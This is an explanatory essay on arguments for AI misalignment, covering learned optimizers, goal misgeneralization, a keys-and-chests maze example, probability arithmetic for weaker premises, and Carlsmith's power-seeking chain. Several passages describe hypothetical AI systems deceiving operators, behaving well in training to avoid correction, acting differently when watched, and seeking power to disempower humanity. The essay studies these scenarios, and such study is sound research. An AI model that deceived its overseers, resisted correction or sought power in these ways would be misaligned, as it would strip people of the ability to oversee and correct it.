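# Plausibility and severity when arguments for AI misalignment use weaker premises

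## What is the learned-optimizer assumption, and what is left when it is dropped?

AI misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its designers intended. The concern is greatest for very capable systems, which can do a lot of damage if they pursue the wrong goal. One source of misalignment is a badly written specification, where the designers reward something that only resembles what they want and the system delivers that instead. Another is the learning process, which may produce a system with a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards, even when the designers reward the right thing.

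A well-known argument about learned goals assumes that training produces a learned optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for good actions according to an objective stored inside it. Later versions of the argument drop the search and assume only that a trained system could competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Training as selection

Programmers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They choose a neural network with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a score for how well the network is doing. A learning algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this as selecting, from all the networks that the parameters could encode, one that does well by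 the score. The base objective is this score, which can be a loss to reduce or a reward to increase.

A network's good score doesn't show how the network achieves it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the purpose for which training selects a system from the goal, if any, that the system pursues. In their sense, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. This definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, not what the system achieves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching by going through possible tools until one held water. An image classifier usually isn't an optimizer either, because gradient descent did the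 searching, for parameters that give low error, and the finished classifier just maps pictures to labels. But a chess program that looks several moves ahead and picks the line with the best evaluation is an optimizer even if it plays badly.

Gradient descent might find a network that works like the chess program. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing agent that searches a tree of possible futures as part of estimating each action's value. Its designers built the search in, but a sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn something similar without anyone intending it. There would then be two optimizers, the learning algorithm and the network it produced. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A plainer name is "learned optimizer". The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

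The learning algorithm, not a programmer, sets a learned optimizer's objective, and it can settle on any objective that produces good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy maze to show how this can go wrong. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. This reward correctly specifies the goal, but an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same score on all of those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the red objective would navigate as skilfully as one with the door objective, but it would go to a red object instead of a door.

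Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the learned optimizer's own objective. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers want. In their usage, inner misalignment requires a learned optimizer. Many later writers use the term more broadly, for any gap between the base objective and the goal that the trained model acts on. The broader sense is better for comparing arguments because it leaves open whether the model performs search.

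Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that search makes a system's behavioural objective more informative. They define this as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from watching the system act. Any system has one, but a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap, which doesn't help predict anything. A system that searches, picking its outputs by an internal criterion, is more likely to push coherently in one direction, including in situations that training never covered. The paper draws an analogy with evolution. Selection for reproductive fitness produced plants, which run fixed heuristics, and humans, whose brains pursue goals and who can therefore do things entirely new to evolution, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Deceptive alignment, the gravest scenario in the paper, also draws on an ability to plan. In this scenario, a model with a goal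 other than the intended one behaves well in training because it expects to be corrected if it doesn't.

Yet in a footnote to the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues concede that search is a stand-in for their actual concern, optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to make coherence likely, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

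### Three nested premises

If search may not be necessary, an argument for misalignment can use a weaker premise, one that is true whenever the original is true and in other cases too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described three levels of the worry in a comment on Matthew Barnett's 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* These levels translate into three premises.

- The search premise: training produces a learned optimizer that competently pursues a wrong objective. (Shah's version also includes an explicit model of the world, which the 2019 definition does not mention.)
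- The wrong-goal premise: training produces a model that competently pursues a wrong goal, however it works inside. Describing the model as goal-directed makes sense of what it does, and the goal differs from the base objective.
- The bad-generalization premise: training produces a model that behaves harmfully in new circumstances, in any way whatever.

Harmful behaviour of this last, unrestricted kind is often called malign generalization. Barnett, who credits the term to Hjalmar Wijk, defines it by its outcome. Developers train a system on one objective, but in deployment it produces a different result, so bad that they would have preferred the system to fail completely. The system doesn't need to have a goal for this to happen. For example, a steering system might encounter a kind of glare absent from its training and begin to swerve in no particular pattern, which is more dangerous than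 if the car had simply stopped.

Paul Christiano, whose earlier writing Wijk cited for the term, meant something narrower. In a passage that *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* quotes, Christiano holds that a malign failure has to use the model's intelligence to do something actively bad, so random swerving would not qualify. A network trained by gradient descent can behave intelligently only through mechanisms that training has exercised, so the failure must reuse those mechanisms under different conditions. Christiano's sense is close to the wrong-goal premise, while Barnett's covers any failure with a bad enough result.

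### The agent that follows keys

Chests and Keys, a small game Barnett designed, best separates the wrong-goal premise from the search premise. An agent moves around a maze and picks up keys by stepping onto them. Stepping onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up both. Only opening chests earns reward. In the training mazes, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that goes from key to key will keep running into chests on the way. "Go to the nearest key" is therefore a good way to earn reward, even though picking up keys is not itself rewarded.

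The test mazes reverse the proportions, with many keys and few chests. An agent that still heads for the nearest key will fill its inventory and leave most of its reward uncollected.

On Barnett's account, such an agent needs very little inside it. A simple feedforward network, which passes its input once through a series of layers and reads off an action, could implement the rule of moving toward a key if one is in sight and along the wall otherwise. The network doesn't compare plans. It makes a selection only at the end, when it takes the action with the highest output value. An observer who saw only the agent's path would reasonably conclude that it was searching the maze for ways to get more keys. The observer would be wrong about the mechanism but could still predict correctly where the agent goes next.

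So the wrong-goal premise can hold where the search premise fails. The agent is competent, its behaviour is directed at keys, and keys are the wrong target. Barnett also suggested how to check for the wrong target without opening up the network, in an exchange that appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. One would write two comparison agents by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and see which of them the trained agent resembles. A close match with the key collector would be striking evidence of misalignment, whatever the network was doing internally. (Researchers did later train agents in this game, and with keys made plentiful the agents collected too many.)

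The example shows only that the two premises are different. An agent that hoards keys in a grid harms nobody, and its rule would fail in a maze where the path to a key led away from the wall and out of sight of the key.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave the wrong-goal premise a definition that experimenters can apply. Training scores a network only on the training data, so two settings of its parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well there but behave differently on new data. Which one training yields depends on the leanings of the network and the learning algorithm (their inductive biases) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Many of the failures on new data are plain incompetence. To isolate the others, the paper defines two terms.

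A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might involve rewording the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a given setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there without any tuning.

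Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting:

- the model is capable of what the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Goal misgeneralization also requires correct feedback in training, unlike specification gaming, in which the score itself favours the wrong behaviour. The feedback is correct for every case it covers, but it does not cover enough cases to rule out the unintended goal.

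Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a pattern in behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a thing as though it had beliefs and aims when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. They state outright that the model need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. Goals are also relative to a setting, so a model has training goals and test goals, and several goals may fit its behaviour in the same setting. For example, "collect keys" and "open chests" both describe the agent well in the original Chests and Keys mazes, but only "collect keys" does in the reversed mazes.

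Di Langosco and colleagues, who studied the phenomenon earlier in reinforcement learning, required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn low reward. Shah and colleagues add the capability requirement, so if the model could not have done the intended task, they count the case as a failure of capability. The key-following agent plausibly meets this requirement. It can cross a maze and already opens chests when it walks into them, so a little more training on mazes with few chests should redirect it. An agent that got stuck in a corner of the new maze would not meet the requirement, however little reward it earned.

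The definition is loose about what counts as a goal. Nearly any behaviour is consistent with some goal if behaving in exactly that way can be the goal, so even a bottle cap would count as having one. When choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible, but they leave what makes a task non-trivial to judgement.

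Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as the type of goal misgeneralization in which the model runs a search with an explicitly represented objective. Strictly, this is true only of learned optimizers with the wrong objective, since one with the right objective would not be misgeneralizing. Shah and colleagues also equate inner misalignment with goal misgeneralization, which is the broad usage of "inner misalignment".

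The definition does not mention harm, however, so the three premises no longer nest neatly. Shah and colleagues report a language model that asked its user "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2, which meets their definition but is only a nuisance. Shah's 2019 comment avoided this problem by including malign generalization in the middle level as well as the most general one. Without that clause, the wrong-goal premise covers additional cases, many of them harmless.

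### How the search came to be dropped

Doubts about the 2019 definition came early. *Selection vs Control*, a forum post responding to the paper, objected that the word "optimizer" covers both selection, roughly weighing many candidates before choosing one, and control, roughly steering a single course of events as it unfolds. The 2019 paper's definition covered only selection and explicitly excluded control, a choice the post calls not obviously right. When Barnett proposed the Chests and Keys game, Shah asked in the comments why it mattered whether the agent was performing a search. Shah thought the risk came from capabilities that generalize when the objective does not, whether or not the agent searches.

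Barnett set out the full objection in late 2019, shortly after a conversation with Shah, so their views are not independent. Half of the objection was the example of the key-following network. The other half was that humans do not meet the definition of a learned optimizer, though they are supposed to be the model case because evolution produced them and they pursue goals of their own. Someone making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most. Heuristics have already narrowed the options to those few, and there is little reason to think that the brain compares them against an explicit objective function. If humans are dangerous without being optimizers in the required sense, then danger does not require an optimizer.

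Several commenters resisted the claim about humans. One cited the September 11 attackers, who must have searched through possible plans for one that served their purpose. Barnett accepted that some deliberation meets the definition, but replied that it is a small part of what people do. Another commenter answered with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing except escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but otherwise reads and socializes. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning a breakout. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, the chance that all five fail together by accident is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and Carol stays inside. Bob, like Alice, will arrange for all five to fail at the same moment. On this view, explicit search for ways to achieve a misaligned goal matters if it makes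 up any appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

The prison example is a good answer to the point about humans. It shows that a system can be mostly heuristics and still be dangerous because of the small part that plans. If humans are like this, the danger they pose is no evidence that a system can be dangerous without search. The example does not address the key-following network, which does not plan for even an hour a day. Shah's reply was about remedies. Someone who takes the 2019 definition literally might build tools to find the objective written in a network's weights and check that it is the right one. Shah doubted that this would work on a system like Bob, even though such a system is still risky.

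When a commenter asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without a learned optimizer, Barnett conceded that the post had not argued the point adequately and fell back on the argument from humans. A follow-up in January 2020 offered a lunar lander as an example. Another commenter was unsure but thought that all the models most worth worrying about probably perform search in some meaningful sense, at least as much as humans do.

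The most consequential reply came from Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors of the 2019 paper, who divided its message into two claims. "Optimisers" is the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and Mikulik was happy to give it up. "Mesa≠Base" is the claim that, whatever the right description of agents turns out to be, their own goals in general differ from the reward that shaped them. Mikulik called the latter the primary claim and regretted that the paper had so entangled the two. Humans, on this reading, are no counterexample. They may or may not be optimizers, but their goals are plainly not evolution's. (More than a year later Mikulik wrote that "mesa-optimisation" had been the wrong name, and that "learned goal-directedness" would have been nearer the mark.)

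Mikulik and Shah still differed over how far to weaken the assumption. Shah had suggested falling back on malign generalization while looking for a better view. Mikulik thought this gave up too much, because malign generalization makes no reference to goals, and solutions would probably come from a definite view of how agents are built. Mikulik thought that talk of optimization involved too much theory but that talk of goals did not. In the end, Shah wanted researchers to worry mainly about the middle level and to test their proposed solutions against it. Mikulik agreed, adding that this was how Mikulik had usually used the term "mesa-optimiser".

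Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) describes disagreement about the change. Some wanted to drop the "baggage" of optimization, a term nobody yet understood well. Others expected to need optimization and agency again even after starting without them. Shah also says the original definition has the advantage of specifying a particular mechanism by which the risk arises.

The wrong-goal premise does not require internal search, so it covers the key follower and, on any theory of the brain, humans. It can also apply to a network whose inner workings nobody has deciphered. But the search was the reason to expect a misaligned system to be coherent and resourceful in new situations. An agent that searches could work out a route to a key that no training maze had prepared it for, while the key follower can go only where its rule leads. The question is therefore whether the wider premise adds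 systems about as dangerous as a learned optimizer with the wrong objective, or mostly systems like the key follower.

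## How does a weaker premise change probability, severity and expected harm?

Some consequences of moving from the search premise to the wrong-goal premise follow from arithmetic alone, while the rest depend on how much harm the added cases do.

Let O be "a misaligned learned optimizer arises" and G be "a model competently pursues a wrong goal". O lies inside G, because a misaligned learned optimizer is one kind of model that competently pursues a wrong goal. Let A be the remainder of G, in which some model competently pursues a wrong goal but no misaligned learned optimizer arises. (A future with both sorts of system counts under O.) Then

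P(G) = P(O) + P(A)

and since P(A) can't be negative, P(G) is at least as large as P(O).

### What the added cases contribute

Write S(O), S(A) and S(G) for the average severity in each group of cases, on any scale where 0 means no harm. Then

S(G) = [P(O) × S(O) + P(A) × S(A)] ÷ P(G)

This is a weighted mean, with each group weighted by its share of G's probability. If the A cases have any chance of happening, adding them lowers the average exactly when they are milder on average than the O cases, and raises it when they are worse. That they are milder is a separate assumption, and the usual reason for it is that a system without search may be less resourceful.

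Expected harm is probability multiplied by average severity. For G it comes to

P(G) × S(G) = P(O) × S(O) + P(A) × S(A)

The first term on the right is the expected harm from O alone. The second can't be negative, because harm can't be, so the total for G is never below the total for O. (Someone who counted benefits against harms could get a different answer, since a system with a slightly wrong goal may still be useful. Severity here counts only the harm.)

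An example with invented numbers shows how differently these quantities can change. Suppose O has a probability of 0.10 and an average severity of 50, while G has a probability of 0.50. The cases that G adds then have a probability of 0.40. Suppose these added cases have an average severity of 5 and a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with a 30% chance for an O case.

| | O: learned optimizer | A: added cases | G: any wrong goal |
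|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average severity | 50 | 5 | 14 |
| Expected harm | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Chance of catastrophe, given the case | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe by this route | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Moving to the weaker premise, G, raises the premise's probability from 10% to 50%. Average severity falls from 50 to 14, but expected harm rises by 40%, from 5 to 7. The chance of catastrophe given the premise falls from 30% to 7.6%, while the overall chance rises from 3.0% to 3.8%. Someone who saw only the conditional figures would think the danger had fallen, and someone who saw only the premise's probability might think it had grown fivefold. Learned optimizers make up a fifth of G's probability in this example but account for about 71% of its expected harm and 79% of its chance of catastrophe.

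These changes come from counting more cases, while the world stays the same. The calculation under the stronger premise left out the 2 units of harm from the added cases.

Weakening a premise can also raise expected harm without raising the chance of catastrophe. If the added cases were all nuisances, like the language model that asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum, they would add a little expected harm and no catastrophes. The overall chance of catastrophe would then stay at 3.0% however probable G became. The chance of catastrophe given G would fall from 6% when G has a probability of 0.50 to about 3.2% when G has a probability of 0.95.

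### The doubt moves to the next step

An argument for catastrophe needs at least one premise about what training produces and another that links that product to catastrophe. Weakening the first premise makes it more plausible but makes the second less plausible, because the second must then cover more systems. For example, "if a model competently pursues a wrong goal, catastrophe follows" applies to every system covered by "if a misaligned learned optimizer arises, catastrophe follows", and to others as well.

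Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too, and the probability of that is no more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams developed the theory around this result, though Patrick Suppes had proved it first, in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

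The rule guarantees a nearly certain conclusion when an argument has few premises and each is nearly certain, but it may guarantee nothing when there are many. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that any particular ticket will lose has an uncertainty of one in a thousand. Together, the 1,000 claims entail that no ticket wins, which is certainly false. This is consistent with the rule because their uncertainties add up to 1.

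In the worked example, the rule shows how weakening the premise shifts doubt from the premise to the link. Read as a material conditional, the link "if O, then catastrophe" is false only when O happens and catastrophe doesn't, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. The premise O has a 90% probability of being false. These add up to 97%, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 3%. The weaker premise, G, has a 50% probability of being false, and its link has a 46.2% probability (0.50 × 0.924), so the probability of catastrophe is at least 3.8%. Weakening the premise therefore reduces doubt about the premise by 40 points and increases doubt about the link by 39.2 points. The difference of 0.8 points is the probability of catastrophe in the cases that G adds.

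In both versions the rule's lower limit equals the true figure, because the two premises can't be false together. In a longer argument, the limit is usually below the true figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement for arguments in which one premise can stand in for another. Suppose a conclusion needs p and either q or r, where p has an uncertainty of 1/11 and q and r have 2/11 each. Adding all three uncertainties caps the conclusion's uncertainty at 5/11. But "q or r" is false only if both are false, which has a probability of at most 2/11, so the cap drops to 3/11. The premise "q or r" is weaker than q, but using it here doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the conclusion follows equally well from q and from r.

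*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the misalignment step an either-or form: a system can acquire a wrong goal through specification gaming or through goal misgeneralization. Hadshar found the evidence for specification gaming strong, with dozens of examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles hitting them, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. But none of the examples was catastrophic, and Hadshar considered it unclear whether specification gaming would ever be extreme enough to threaten humanity. The premise that some AI systems will game their specifications is therefore almost certainly true, and nearly all of the doubt is about whether this would lead to disaster.

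### What an arguer can defend

The figures so far describe the risk as if every number were known. People who argue about AI don't know these numbers, and they can assert only what the evidence can justify to a given audience.

Suppose an arguer can defend a 10% chance of O and a 30% chance of catastrophe given O. That gives a lower bound of 3%. With the weaker premise, the arguer can defend a 50% chance of G. But G covers a mixed group of systems about which little is known, so the arguer can defend only a 5% lower bound on the chance of catastrophe given G. The new bound is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. In the worked example, the true chance of catastrophe by this route is 3.8%. Switching premises therefore lowers the bound the arguer can defend, even though the weaker premise covers more risk and the actual risk has not changed.

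An arguer who still holds the old evidence doesn't have to lower the bound. The O cases lie inside G, and they alone contribute a 3% probability of catastrophe, or 6% given G. The bound falls only if the arguer gives up the claim about learned optimizers altogether. But arguers usually switch premises in order to give up that claim, because the audience didn't believe it.

Which argument is better depends on how likely the audience thinks the stronger premise, O, is. If the audience gives learned optimizers only a 1% chance, the original argument supports a probability of 0.3%, while the argument from the weaker premise still supports 2.5%. With the other numbers held fixed, the weaker premise gives the better bound only if the audience gives O less than about an 8.3% chance.

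Two people who agree about AI can therefore disagree about whether a weaker premise helps. One is asking how much harm the premise covers, which weakening it can only increase, while the other is asking how much of that harm someone can establish, which may increase or decrease.

### A chain of six premises

Real arguments for catastrophe have more than two steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out one with six, all concerning the period up to 2070:

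1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
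4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

Carlsmith gives each premise after the first a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance that all six premises hold, whereas adding up separate uncertainties gives only a lower bound. The product was about 5% in April 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

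In a long chain of premises, small changes in each probability can double the final estimate. If all six probabilities were equal, 61% each would give about 5%, and 68% each would give about 10%. (Carlsmith rated the premises separately, so equal probabilities are only an illustration.) Few people could say with confidence whether they believe something at 61% or at 68%, so the original estimate had to be highly unstable, as Carlsmith said it was.

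Carlsmith's first premise already includes something close to the search premise, since it requires systems that plan using a model of the world. Dropping the planning requirement would make the first premise more likely but the later ones less likely, because Carlsmith's reason to expect power-seeking is that a planning system that understands its situation strategically will see that power helps it achieve its goals. The product of the probabilities could still rise, but only by the probability that non-planning systems would cause a catastrophe.

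Multiplying probabilities along a chain can make almost any claim look improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give a step 95% even when that is the right probability. Four steps at 95% multiply to 81%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 80% ends up with 41%. People also forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge a later one. If the first four of Carlsmith's premises have come true, a lot has already gone wrong, so the fifth should look more likely than it does today. A chain also covers only one route to an outcome that might come about in several ways.

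In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that there are questions here but replies that leaving a claim whole carries the opposite risk, because it can hide how many things have to be true for the claim to hold. Someone who asks only "will AI disempower humanity?" may picture one vivid sequence of events without noticing that it has six parts. This is a fair answer, but the original bias remains, and nobody has measured which of the two is larger. The best protection is probably to estimate the whole claim and the chain separately and, when the two estimates disagree, to look for the step responsible.

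The complaint about missing routes bears most directly on weaker premises. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies it to a single step, the claim that an AI capable of scientific work could quickly outperform humans. Any one of several advantages would be enough, including speed, mathematical ability and the option of running on more hardware. If there were four such routes, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 76%. The reassuring alternative requires both that such systems reach roughly human scientific ability and that they stay near it long enough for people to adapt. Assuming independence favours a high figure for the four routes, since whatever blocked one advantage might well block the others. Even so, the premise that at least one route works is weaker than the premise that a particular route does, so an estimate that counts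 only the most familiar route will be too low.

How someone divides an argument into steps can matter more than the probabilities they assign. In another forum discussion of AI risk, a commenter gave probabilities for four successive steps and arrived at about 1.2%. The commenter then merged the two middle steps into the single claim that a large fraction of AI systems have a motive to usurp power and can do so by coordinating. With 80% for the step before it, 10% for the merged step and 99% for the last, the product is about 8%.

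Weakening a premise can also add little to the risk of catastrophe. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed Carlsmith's argument and described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, thought that the general version wasn't enough and that catastrophe depended on one of two specific premises. Either many AI systems deceive people in a correlated way over a long period, or one system's capabilities increase so suddenly that nothing can compete with it ("foom"). Otherwise, on this view, rivals and institutions would keep misaligned AI in check, as they now do with misaligned companies and states. In terms of the worked example, Aschenbrenner accepted that the wider premise covers more cases but thought the added cases contributed very little to the risk of catastrophe.

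Carlsmith answered by separating the claim that a single misaligned system takes over the world from the claim that people lose power to some set of misaligned systems. In the second case, misaligned systems in general become far more capable than cooperating humans using whatever tools they still control. This doesn't require a single winner or a sudden leap. Carlsmith compares it to how chimpanzees have lost out to humans as a whole, even though no one human has conquered the world and humans constantly compete with each other. The comparison shows that competition among the strong needn't protect the weak, but it doesn't establish that people would be in the chimpanzees' position, since people would have some control over how the systems were built and where they ran. Both sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about the conditional probability that humans and their tools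 would stay competitive, which is where Carlsmith expected much of the disagreement to be.

### Fewer assumptions or different ones

The philosopher Karl Popper made the link between boldness and improbability central to his account of science. The more a claim asserts, the more possibilities it rules out and the more ways it can be false. "It will rain on Friday and on Saturday" can't be more probable than "it will rain on Friday". Popper concluded that scientists can't aim for theories that are both informative and probable, and that they should prefer informative ones because theories that rule out more are easier to test.

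AI researchers have had much the same disagreement about which catastrophe scenario to work on. Members of DeepMind's AGI safety team described the scenario they found most plausible, in which a system plans toward a wrong goal, seeks power as a means and deceives its operators. A commenter was surprised that people thought this was the most likely failure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs as its reward, already selects for outputs that mislead the raters, whether or not the model plans anything. The commenter found a scenario of Paul Christiano's more likely, in which AI systems deliver what people can measure instead of what they want. The commenter argued that if disaster can happen without the extra assumptions, then naively the scenario with fewer assumptions should be more probable.

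One of the team replied that "the least conjunctive story for doom is 'doom happens'". That story is the most probable, but it is useless because it suggests no remedy. On this view, a detail is worth adding if it keeps most of the probability and suggests a remedy. The researcher thought explicit deception did both, and guessed at odds of 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve it. A system that explicitly deceives people must in some sense know that its designers would object to what it is doing. The suggested remedy is to try to extract that knowledge from the system, which is easier than specifying all of human values.

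The reasoning behind the 20 to 1 figure starts from people's ability to switch an AI off. An AI that starts out in a data centre under human control, and never thinks about deceiving anyone, will ask people to help with its undesirable plans, and they will stop it. Systems that can think about deception should also arrive well before systems powerful enough to ignore people. Rohin Shah has expressed a similar view. AI Impacts, a research group that interviews AI researchers, summarized Shah as believing that if misaligned AI leads to extinction, it almost certainly does so through deception. This is compatible with Shah's wish to drop the search premise, because Shah can doubt that a dangerous system must search over plans against an explicit objective and still think that it must mislead people to succeed.

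The 20 to 1 ratio is a guess about catastrophes and doesn't estimate how common deceptive systems will be. At that ratio, dropping the deception requirement adds only 5% to the risk the story covers, so a risk of 10% would become 10.5%. In the worked example, the O cases outweigh the added ones by 3.75 to 1, so weakening the premise raises the total by more than a quarter. At even odds, the total would double. One researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI has suggested a split close to that, attributing about half of the existential risk from misalignment to deceptive alignment. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 20 to 1 ratio, because deceptive alignment is only one way for a system to deceive people. Still, the two imply very different answers about how much risk a story that requires deception leaves out.

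The commenter's argument has a gap, because a weaker premise is guaranteed to be at least as probable as a stronger one only when it covers all the same cases. "Disaster, with or without deliberate deception" must be at least as likely as disaster with deliberate deception, because it covers those cases too. Christiano's scenario doesn't cover those cases, so it can still be less likely even if it has fewer parts. It also needed further assumptions. Another participant asked whether deception alone was enough, since a language model can mislead everyone it talks to without pursuing any larger plan. The commenter answered that AI would come to run many large systems because that would be profitable, and that markets would favour AI that gained power by deceiving people, whether or not it meant to. This version assumes less about what goes on inside an AI than the deliberate deception scenario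 does, but more about the economy around it.

The two also differed over what counts as explicit deception. The commenter pointed out that people mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or by behaving better when someone is watching, without reasoning it through. Training that rewards misleading outputs might produce similar habits in an AI, and in that case a search of its thoughts for a plan to deceive would find none. The researcher agreed that this was plausible and loosened the definition to require only that the system at some point compute some form of reason why the deceptive action was better. The commenter mostly accepted this but noted that a practised system may never consider the honest action.

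Broadening the notion of deception also weakens a premise. The broader notion covers more of the ways things could go wrong, and so more of the probability that they do, but it gives researchers a vaguer thing to look for. A thought about deceiving people is a fairly definite target for someone examining a model's internals. A way of thinking that training happened to favour because it deceives people is much less definite.

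## Does severe harm require a learned optimizer?

The worked example used illustrative numbers, with a 30% chance that a misaligned learned optimizer would cause a catastrophe and a 2% chance for the cases that the wrong-goal premise adds. Weakening the premise trades severity for plausibility only if the true gap is also wide. People usually expect a wide gap because they think search, or something close to it, is what makes a misaligned system dangerous.

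### Why search might matter

Rules fixed in training cover the situations that training covered, whereas a system that searches can work out an action for the situation in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues turned this idea into a small model. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. The learning algorithm has P bits to spend. It can spend them all on tuning rules for the N kinds of situation the system will face. Or it can spend some of them, f(x), on producing a system that does x bits of searching for itself each time it acts. If every kind of situation needs its own rules, the learning algorithm must divide its tuning N ways, but the system can apply its full search to every situation. The total for each situation is

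(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a 20-bit search takes 200 bits to produce. With 5 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 200 bits for each kind, which is better than the mixture's 180. With 10 kinds, the two tie. With 100 kinds, rules alone provide 10 bits for each and the mixture provides 28. Tic-tac-toe is at the simple end, since a few rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go are at the other end, and the best programs for them in 2019 used a tree search that their designers had built in.

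Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its assumption that each kind of situation needs completely separate rules heavily favours search. Real situations have a lot in common, and a rule such as "follow the wall" works in many different mazes. The more widely a rule applies, the more varied the world has to be before search is worth using.

Compactness is another reason to expect search. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter than the behaviour it generates. For example, a general method for finding paths takes up much less space than a list of every turn through a long maze. With a strong enough bias toward short descriptions, training on a single maze could produce a network that solves any maze.

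Other pressures make a learned optimizer less likely. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible circuit for solving a problem is never an optimizer. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search procedure may be useless, which would make a complete one harder to reach.

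In a later forum debate, defenders of the compactness argument held that varied training should produce one or a few general problem-solving routines, because a huge collection of special-purpose rules is not compact. Skeptics replied that gradient descent favours solutions that still work when the parameters change a little, rather than the shortest program, and that a bundle of heuristics can have that robustness. One skeptic added that a single pass through a standard network can't loop, which makes search awkward to implement. Another pointed out that people don't search in every situation.

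The defenders answered that their routine could break a problem into parts, reuse old solutions and reason by analogy, rather than list and score candidates. They required only that it could take in a goal and work out how to reach it. This is a reasonable description of a capable system, but such a system is no longer clearly a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense. The argument from compactness supports general problem-solving better than it supports search against an explicit objective.

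Search isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* distinguishes a search that a system runs as part of a task from an attempt to change the world. A system can find the biggest rock in a list of sizes by search alone, but acquiring the biggest rock there is requires action, which could bring the system into conflict with people who own rocks. A bias toward simplicity might give a language model a search routine for answering questions, but according to the post, there is no apparent reason it would also give the model aims outside the conversation. Given an unfamiliar question, such a model would probably just answer well or badly.

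A commenter objected that any process that produces a powerful optimizer's input-output behaviour on one dataset will probably also produce a powerful optimizer in many other domains. The post's author still expected ordinary question-answering to be safe, but made an exception for a model trained on long conversations with rewards that arrive over time. Such a model is already learning to influence a person to get a later result, so it could do harm without any new kind of ability if the direction of that influence is slightly wrong.

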